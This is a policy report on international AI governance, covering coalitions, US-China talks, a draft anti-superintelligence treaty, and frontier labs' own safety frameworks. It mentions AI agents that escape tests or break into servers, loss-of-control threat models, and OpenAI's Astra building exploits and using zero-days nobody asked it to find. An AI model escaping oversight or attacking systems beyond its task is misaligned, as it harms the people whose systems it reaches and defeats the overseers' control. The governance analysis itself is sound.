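Five of the six confirmed states endorsed the September call at its launch, and France is the only addition. Fifteen of the launch signatories, including Germany, Spain, Singapore and Kenya, are not on the Paris list. The meeting was small and Macron may not have invited them all, so their absence does not necessarily mean they objected.

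Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the Élysée's announcement sets no timetable or sanctions, and the declaration doesn't either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power. The Call also sets no agreed limit on risk, so two companies could both honour it while one released a model that the other considered too dangerous. The nearest thing to an obligation is a joint commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most obvious authority is American, and the United States has not signed. The text doesn't specify whose standards apply when a company works in several countries.

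### What the members can bargain with

**Access to the European market.** The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

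None of this needs a new agreement. Companies that sell in Europe already owe regulators some of what they promised Macron in the Paris Call, so that part of the Call is redundant for them. The Call adds most outside the EU and for models that a lab trains or uses internally without selling them, because a regulator whose power comes from controlling sales has less leverage there.

A company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that handled images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Europeans then go without the product but still face much of the risk, because an escaped AI agent can reach their servers. Using the power may also provoke American tariffs, which Trump has threatened against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

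Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so France, Finland and the Netherlands, which are in the Paris group, can't use that power themselves. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list for Paris and asked in a heading whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

**Positions in the chip supply chain.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. Japanese firms supply much of the specialised equipment and chemicals. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, though its government did not sign at the launch in September and was not on the Paris lists. Together these countries could do great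 damage to AI development anywhere by withholding supplies.

That is also why the threat is hard to believe. Chipmakers would keep running the machines they already own, so a cut-off would take time to affect the labs. It would also hurt the coalition's own industries and Taiwan's. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal claim to control where they go. Japan belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led bloc for AI supply chains, and would have to act against its partner. Existing Dutch and Japanese export controls support American policy. Neither of the autumn texts mentions chips. The position is probably more useful as a reason for Washington to consult these governments than as a threat.

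**Expertise in testing models.** The British AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, and Japan has a similar institute. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited its expertise after the Paris meeting and said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Such an institute can find a dangerous flaw before a product goes on sale, which helps both the lab and the public, and it gives a government some basis for doubting a company's claims. This is the least threatening form of leverage, and it could spread quickly to countries that lack such expertise. It is also fragile, because the labs give the British institute access voluntarily, and a lab that dislikes its conclusions can stop cooperating unless a law requires it to continue.

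**Models of their own.** Some people want the middle powers to build advanced AI themselves. In November 2025, two officials of the Paris Peace Forum signed a note by Yoshua Bengio and others that called on mid-sized economies to develop advanced AI together. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quotes the note's warning that countries without their own models or computing hardware face a choice between "dependence and weakness". Gomez similarly urged democracies at the G7 to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable.

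A joint project to build rival models would make it less painful for coalition members to ban American or Chinese models. But according to Epoch AI's figures, only about 18% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is outside the United States and China, and American companies probably own some of that. The project would also add a competitor to the race that its members want to slow, unless they held it to stricter rules than they could impose on anyone else.

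### Britain's plan for the G20

On the eve of the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that he would use the United Kingdom's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which consists of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays his argument from Politico that Britain can act as an "honest broker" because it has good relations with the EU, the United States and China, and because the AI Security Institute gives it technical authority.

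The G20 avoids the main weakness of the two autumn texts, since a British proposal there would reach Washington and Beijing without either having to join a group set up by others. India and Brazil would also take part. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block a text there, whereas in Paris it could only decline to sign. The G20 also cannot enforce what it agrees.

Burnham has adjusted his message to that fact. He said expert warnings had made him think again about AI, but he didn't want to be a "doom-monger". He planned to assure Trump that Britain's approach would be measured. Trump has acknowledged some risks but has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". After the Paris meeting, Downing Street spoke of both cooperation on risk and the benefits it hopes for, such as treatments for cancer and dementia. The whole G20 is more likely to agree on benefits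 than on risks, and a text about benefits could pass without requiring anyone to test a model. That would give Burnham a deal to announce, but it might contain less than the Paris Call.

### Whether the leaders will follow

The United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI compute, have signed neither text. Supporters of the coalitions can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris Call even though their government has not, and that companies' conduct is what matters. They can also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which came to influence banking far beyond its founding members.

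The coalition is weaker than the comparison with the Task Force suggests. The Task Force's founders included the United States and controlled much of the world's financial system, so a country that ignored their rules risked its access to foreign banks. A lab in California or Beijing that ignored Finland, Norway and Canada would lose customers but keep its chips, its engineers and its home market. Only the EU can threaten a comparable loss. The company signatures are progress, but Google, Meta and every major Chinese lab have not signed, and a signatory that falls behind one of them will be under pressure to interpret its promises narrowly.

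Keeping agreements open to other countries has also had disappointing results before. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, 58 countries agreed on a declaration about open and ethical AI, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance used the meeting to warn against "excessive regulation", and Britain cited its national interest. Twenty-one months later, neither the United States nor China was on the new list, although Bessent was present. China may have found it easier to endorse general principles than independent tests of frontier models, or it may not have been asked to sign.

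### Enforcing existing law instead

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, would put effort into enforcing existing laws, because a treaty takes years. This argument is strongest in the EU, where the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026. One well-founded order to fix or withdraw a model would probably affect the labs more than another declaration. Weak enforcement would also undermine any future treaty, since labs and foreign governments would conclude that Europeans don't act on the rules they write.

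But European law gives Kenya no right to learn about an incident in an American lab, and it doesn't oblige the United States to report one. Closing those gaps requires an agreement between governments, even if it starts as a simple promise to share reports. The two courses don't compete much for resources, because diplomats write declarations and regulators open investigations. Both need the independent evaluations that the Finnish-Norwegian and Paris texts call for. Delay is a fair objection to the international institution in the September call, which would take years to create, but a weaker one to the incident reports and whistleblower channels, which governments could start with the powers they have.

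### A club that chose its own members

A coalition of the willing also reproduces some of the exclusion that the UN's supporters complain about. When the Finnish-Norwegian call launched, 11 of its 20 states were European, not counting Türkiye. Two of Africa's 54 states took part, and no state from Latin America or the Caribbean did. The Paris group is narrower, with ten companies and six states by Stanciuc's count. Researchers and civil society organisations also took part in Paris, so the group was less tilted towards companies than the ITU's commission in Geneva.

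The organisers have a partial answer to this. Both texts are open to new signatories. The September call asks governments not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and the Paris signatories want evaluation methods and results to be available to countries in different regions. A public repository of test results would help a small health ministry decide whether to buy a model, even if its government had no part in writing the declaration. But a state that joins later signs a text that others wrote. Ho and colleagues' warning about clubs applies here. The practical remedy is to let newcomers change the rules while they are still drafts. The common evaluation framework is still a draft, so the founders could still include Kenya or South Africa, which both backed the September call, in writing it.

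## Agreements and blocs led by the great powers

Neither the United States nor China signed either of the autumn's coalition texts. The great-power approach starts with these two governments, because a rule that both accept would cover most frontier development. They can make an agreement with each other, or one of them can lead a bloc whose members follow its rules in return for chips, models and protection. The US government is trying both. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI supply chains with nine partners, and four days later Trump discussed AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

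### The case for starting with two governments

Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and China. The two governments could therefore regulate most of the world's large training runs through their own laws, and they would have fewer interests to reconcile than the 193 members of the UN.

Neither the United States nor China can stop the development of advanced AI alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrict anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Even if these figures are off, a country that paused alone would give up its lead, whereas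 a joint pause would leave some time to bring in the rest of the world.

The two powers can also offer other states more, and withhold more from them, than countries like Finland and Norway can. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes both powers to attract nearly all other states, first with security and access to AI infrastructure and then, if necessary, with sanctions.

Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that self-interest is enough for the two governments to make a deal, even if they don't trust each other. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about its own labs than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. If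 so, China has a selfish reason to ask how Washington keeps American labs under control.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds the same four fears in the policies of very different governments: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The last is the most disputed, according to the article. This is a problem for the great-power case, because loss of control is the risk where an agreement between the two countries with most of the frontier labs would matter most.

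In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) cite the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while competing for nuclear superiority and for sales of nuclear power technology. Brundage and Werner thought Trump might be suited to a similar bargain with China because he makes deals over shared interests and cares little about defending a liberal order that Beijing resents. Seventeen months later, he and Xi made a small deal on AI.

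### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. After the Hugging Face breach, the Center for American Progress wanted them to go further and discuss "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. It proposed five results for the talks in September:

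1. a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a genuine security threat from frontier AI;
3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping AI under control;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi on the danger.

China had published something close to terms in a post by its state broadcaster, China Central Television. The post called for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition, and for the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own models. On 8 September Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

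Trump received Xi in Washington later that month, and each government then published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November". The passages are otherwise almost identical, and both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents.

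*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese passage doesn't use the term. The term is mostly American branding, but it could cause trouble if an official later argued that an ordinary model's misbehaviour was not an "SI incident". Neither passage specifies what counts as an incident or what one government must tell the other.

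The two passages include two of the think tank's five proposals, the red phone and a date for more talks. They don't define a threat or commit anyone to publish research. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said this might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still saw some value in talks that help each side understand the risks.

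The channel was not working by the middle of November. Bessent had discussed it with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in September, but senior officials still contacted each other directly, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA (2026). Bessent said that the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced models. Accounts of the summit do not mention the channel opening, so the two governments probably still rely on direct contact between officials.

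Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (quoted in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

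The speed is impressive compared with the multilateral talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, which, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, governments had just extended to 2028. But leaders can reach an unwritten understanding without settling the definitions that make such talks slow. Nobody has explained what makes an action "major", or whether a human is "involved" when an officer has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agrees with the two leaders' aim, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. China's military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies.

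The United States is expanding its use of military AI too. Frudd (2026) writes in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Congress has not passed two bills meant to preserve human responsibility for military AI. American officers have no text to consult on what the Shenzhen understanding forbids.

News since then has been more about US-China relations in general than about AI. At the start of December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States wanted to strangle China or change its regime. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time in 2026. That meeting will be the next chance to put the understanding in writing.

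### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, doubt that AI developers will learn to control superintelligence before they build it. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to show what the two powers would have to agree on to stop developers from building it before they can control it. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

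The United States and China would lead the coalition, which aims to include every other state. Each party would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on its territory. Because nobody knows how close a given model is to being dangerous, parties would also give up activities that materially advance progress towards superintelligence. Any development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's aim.

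The central rules limit how much compute may go into a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
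| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban's limit is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better methods will make later models of the same size more capable.

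States would also have to move any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. This threshold is low enough that someone with a small undeclared cluster could break the training limits only very slowly. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and roughly two years to reach 10^24.

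Compute limits fail if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10^22 FLOP what now takes 10^24, and would not need approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI. This is one of its most intrusive parts, but it is hard to drop because without it the limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers.

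An Executive Council governs the system, with the United States and China as its first members. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that does the daily work. The council can act only if every member agrees, and any member can veto a change that the technical body proposes. In an emergency the head of that body can alter the limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

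The council can admit more members or invite selected states to join its debates. Everyone else accepts the council's rules. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, needs a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

States outside the treaty lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a party or an outsider works towards superintelligence, the coalition first responds with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, its members may take stronger measures to disrupt the project. All parties agree at least not to obstruct reasonable measures against outsiders.

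This gives the council a great deal of power over everyone except its two members. If China or the United States broke the treaty, no higher authority could penalise it, and the other would have to respond alone or leave. That is probably unavoidable in any agreement between great powers. Washington and Moscow similarly kept to their arms control agreements as long as each preferred them to the alternative.

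The approval rule is harder to defend politically. A Chinese inspector could stop an American university from training a model far smaller than today's leading ones, and an American inspector could do the same in China. The exceptions would help, but each power could still obstruct the other's science. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create tools an authoritarian government could abuse. They don't think the political will for it exists yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. A working incident channel would be a small step of that kind.

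### A bloc led by the United States

The United States could also form a bloc with friendly countries that excludes China. In December 2025 it started Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said at the time that the initiative did not aim to isolate any one country. On 15 November 2026 the United States and those five countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, together with India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

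Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a copy of the State Department's announcement, gives the main commitments. The signatories consider themselves jointly responsible for sensitive technologies, including the knowledge and components behind them, and for the critical infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on. They want to stop theft and smuggling. They also propose working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and AI security and resilience.

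Little of this limits what a member's own labs may build. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed both the declaration, which is mainly about protecting AI from outsiders, and the Finnish-Norwegian call, which is about protecting people from AI, so governments evidently don't think they have to choose. In the declaration, its members also promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which suggests that each keeps its own. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important places in the chip supply chain, did not sign.

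China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed groups and divisions along ideological lines. By September, Xi had already launched China's own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

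A bloc could do more for safety if its members had to earn their chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how this might work with four institutions:

- National regulators require labs to report large training runs, protect their models from theft and share test results. Over time they could require approval before a run or a release. A company that refuses may not assemble a large number of advanced chips.
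- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, brings these national systems into line and certifies them.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with a certified system may import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies build frontier models together, through a partnership of governments and companies.

The scheme depends on there being few suppliers. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. The scheme also depends on the most capable models continuing to need vast amounts of compute. If developers could build such models with far fewer chips, a ban on imports would lose most of its effect, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less compelling.

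Any government, whether friend or rival, can join this bloc and get the chips by regulating its labs properly. Chip policy doesn't work like that at present. The United States restricts sales to China but allows some under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, and the terms are part of a wider contest over trade and technology. China could reasonably doubt that certification would ever be enough to get it the best hardware.

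A second difficulty is that the threat works only against importers. American companies design most of the leading chips, so the other members would struggle to cut off the United States if it failed inspection, which it might well do. In his executive order of June 2026, Trump asked labs to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model, but he made this voluntary and rejected mandatory licensing. In practice the administration has sometimes been much stricter. It used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. But it has kept the framework secret, so an international agency can't certify the rules.

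Belfield's plan for a joint project ends with agreements with adversaries, so he treats the bloc as a step toward a wider arrangement. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The US administration seems to want the bloc but not the agency. In September 2026 it hosted a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported on the opening day that the administration planned to press the ministers not to create any new institution to govern AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

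The G20 innovation ministerial ended with a consensus statement, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement warned against excessively strict rules for new technologies such as AI, according to the Thai news service RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. The American "Carolina Principles", presented at the same meeting, would reserve new regulation for novel problems. This leaves some room to regulate AI agents that break out of their tests, since that problem is fairly novel.

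Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two statements are consistent if he objects to rules made by bodies in which the United States is one member among many. He seems more willing to accept limits he has negotiated himself with China, the one government he regards as a serious competitor.

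G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December, so the outcome is still open. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, suggests Andy Burnham will avoid any substantial move on AI there. He is more likely to begin private talks and aim for a pact at the summit he hosts in Manchester in November 2027.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Great powers might also restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that this may already be happening. They called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

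A state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger them too. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They could do so because a frontier data centre is large, depends on power and cooling, and has many weak points for spies and hackers to target. They could begin with covert interference and, in the extreme case, bomb the site. A government that expects this has less reason to try to build superintelligence first. To make this deterrent more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and give each other some view of what happens inside.

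Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other or wait for a treaty. Critics reply that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. Under nuclear doctrine a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but to stop a rival's AI project it has to strike first, based on a forecast that the rival is about to succeed. Ordinary commercial progress and a bid for dominance may look the same from outside, especially if the decisive step is a better algorithm. A state could therefore wait too long, or attack a project that was years from its goal.

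Sabotage may also achieve little. The owner can restore a copy of the model elsewhere, and after the first attack it has good reason to hide or harden its facilities. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may build secret facilities anyway as they realize how superintelligence would affect the balance of power. Their treaty would gather chips in known places, where they are easier to monitor and disable, so it would probably make the threat of sabotage more credible.

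Escalation is a more serious danger. A government whose data centres were attacked might not believe that the attack was limited, and both states have nuclear weapons. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival, it might speed up plans to invade Taiwan or attack the chip supply. Defenders can answer that these dangers exist whether or not anyone names them, and that discussing the limits beforehand is safer. That is a good reason to hold talks, but it gives less support to relying on the threat.

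Even a strategy that needs no treaty works better with some cooperation, partly because an accident can be mistaken for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have only hours to decide which it was. An incident channel would at least let Washington explain what had happened.

### Whether rivals can accept equal limits

A deal can make both sides safer and still fail, because each also cares about its position relative to the other. The United States thinks it is ahead, so it would give up more under a common limit. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Bessent announced the military understanding and insisted in the same interview that America must stay ahead. He described Chinese models as dangerous and American labs as the best defence against them. Companies use a similar argument. ABC News'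 *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

Brundage and Werner question how much of a lead over China there is to protect. They think export controls have slowed China but will only delay its development of very powerful AI. The choice would then be whether two powerful rivals have some common rules or none. This argument is persuasive over a decade, but less so to a government that thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, for example because AI will soon speed up its own development.

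Some measures hardly affect the balance. Bessent said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. The Center for American Progress argues similarly that research on keeping AI under control gives no lasting advantage to whoever has it, and that a rival without it may build something dangerous. The think tank sees a case for publishing some American safety work even if China doesn't reciprocate. Relative gains are therefore a weak objection to agreements of this kind, though they are a strong objection to a limit on training, which directly affects who leads.

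Bessent's remark about a pause is also conditional. He ruled out a pause because China would not join one, and it isn't clear that anyone has asked China what terms it would accept. The Center for American Progress admits that his words could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change the American position or that nothing would.

### Whether a deal can survive a crisis

Talks between rivals may stop just when they are needed. Regular talks between the US and Chinese militaries on safety at sea stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. A similar break in talks on AI would come when each side was more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

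The same case offers some reassurance, because the 1998 agreement behind those talks outlived the quarrel. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the militaries have met under it twice a year since 2024, most recently in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Reviving an existing arrangement is easier than negotiating a new one during a crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protected the sensitive information shared through it. He would also give it dedicated technical staff, who could keep talking even when their leaders had stopped.

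The AI arrangements don't have that protection yet. They depend on a few officials who know each other and on two presidents who get along. A successor to Trump would inherit no written text of the Shenzhen understanding. Even a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September visit, was still unfinished in November, partly because US officials disagreed about it.

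The collapse of a full treaty would be more dangerous than the collapse of a telephone line. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the chips would still exist, so a state that left could quickly resume large-scale training. They considered destroying the chips, which might give other governments a decade to react, but thought that strong monitoring and a will to enforce would be enough. That will would be hard to sustain between two governments that have just fallen out.

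### States that had no say

On 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados and António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mottley complained that small states often have no voice in rules that affect them. She wanted an AI lab to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and the right to switch off a system her government had bought. Guterres asked states to agree on a common framework within a year, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China.

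Nothing the two powers have agreed so far would help her. Their channel carries warnings between two capitals, so it gives Barbados no right to hear of an incident, and Australia would not have learned through it about the OpenAI agent in its health portal. The bloc offers members a place in its supply chains, but a small state with no chips, minerals or money to invest has little to contribute.

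Defenders of the great-power approach can reply that an agreement preventing a catastrophe protects Barbados as much as China, whoever wrote it. They can also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats five nuclear powers differently from all other states and still has 191 parties. Many states can accept unequal rules if the alternative is worse and the weaker states get something in return.

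But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving it. The nuclear regime has survived those exceptions, but the draft AI treaty could not survive similar ones if, as Scher and colleagues think, a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. If India refused to let American and Chinese inspectors approve its training runs, the coalition would have to coerce a nuclear-armed country of more than a billion people or give up its main aim.

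That is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to give India and similar states a place on the council from the beginning, which the draft allows. But because every member must agree to a decision, each new member could also block one, and the council would gradually lose the speed that was the main argument for keeping it small.

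## Governance by the frontier labs themselves

Speed is also the main argument for leaving this work to the frontier labs. Governments would need years to create a treaty council and more time to agree on anything, while a lab can change how it trains or releases a model within days. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model they were still developing. The next day the company published this finding in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools.

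The labs also know the most about their own systems. They can examine a model during training, inspect its internal activity and search the records of what its agents did, whereas an outsider usually gets only the finished product. And a lab's rules can apply across borders without a treaty. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse to write attack code, the model refuses in Kenya as well as in California. Open-weight models are the exception, since their users can remove the refusals.

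### How much authority the labs should have

These advantages can support different claims: that the labs should govern alone, that they should act until laws are in place, or that they should help governments design those laws.

Hardly anyone defends governance by the labs alone as a principle, but the Trump administration comes close to it in practice. Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Before the September talks with China, his government floated the idea of asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information about AI-directed cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress called this insufficient after the summer's incidents. The administration has not been consistent, since it also kept two Anthropic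 models off the market for weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the labs to act without waiting for legislation because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Karnofsky (2024) made a fuller version of this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before he joined Anthropic. He argues that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments now, try them out and fix what goes wrong, as they do with early versions of products. He asks critics to worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they answer the questions they list as open.

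Amodei also wants to help design the law, and in November 2026 he published an outline of what it should contain. Most people who want the labs involved probably support both an interim role for them and a role in designing the law. But evidence that a lab can act quickly supports only the interim role, and doesn't show that the lab should decide how much risk everyone else has to bear.

### From a test to a release decision

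Company safety policies mostly consist of what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates it to December 2023 and lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and AI self-improvement among the areas it covers.

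The framework has two relevant levels for hacking, both involving zero-days (security flaws the defenders don't yet know about) and exploits (ways of using a flaw to break in).

| Level | A model reaches it if it can do either of these |
|---|---|
| High | Develop working zero-day exploits that attack well-defended systems remotely, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
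| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |

High and Critical differ mainly in how much of the work still needs a person. In late 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach High. It first released a model that it treated as High in February 2026, and Astra became its first model at Critical.

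OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because the answers could have been in the training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) that nobody had asked it to find. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built a working attack that ran Astra's commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

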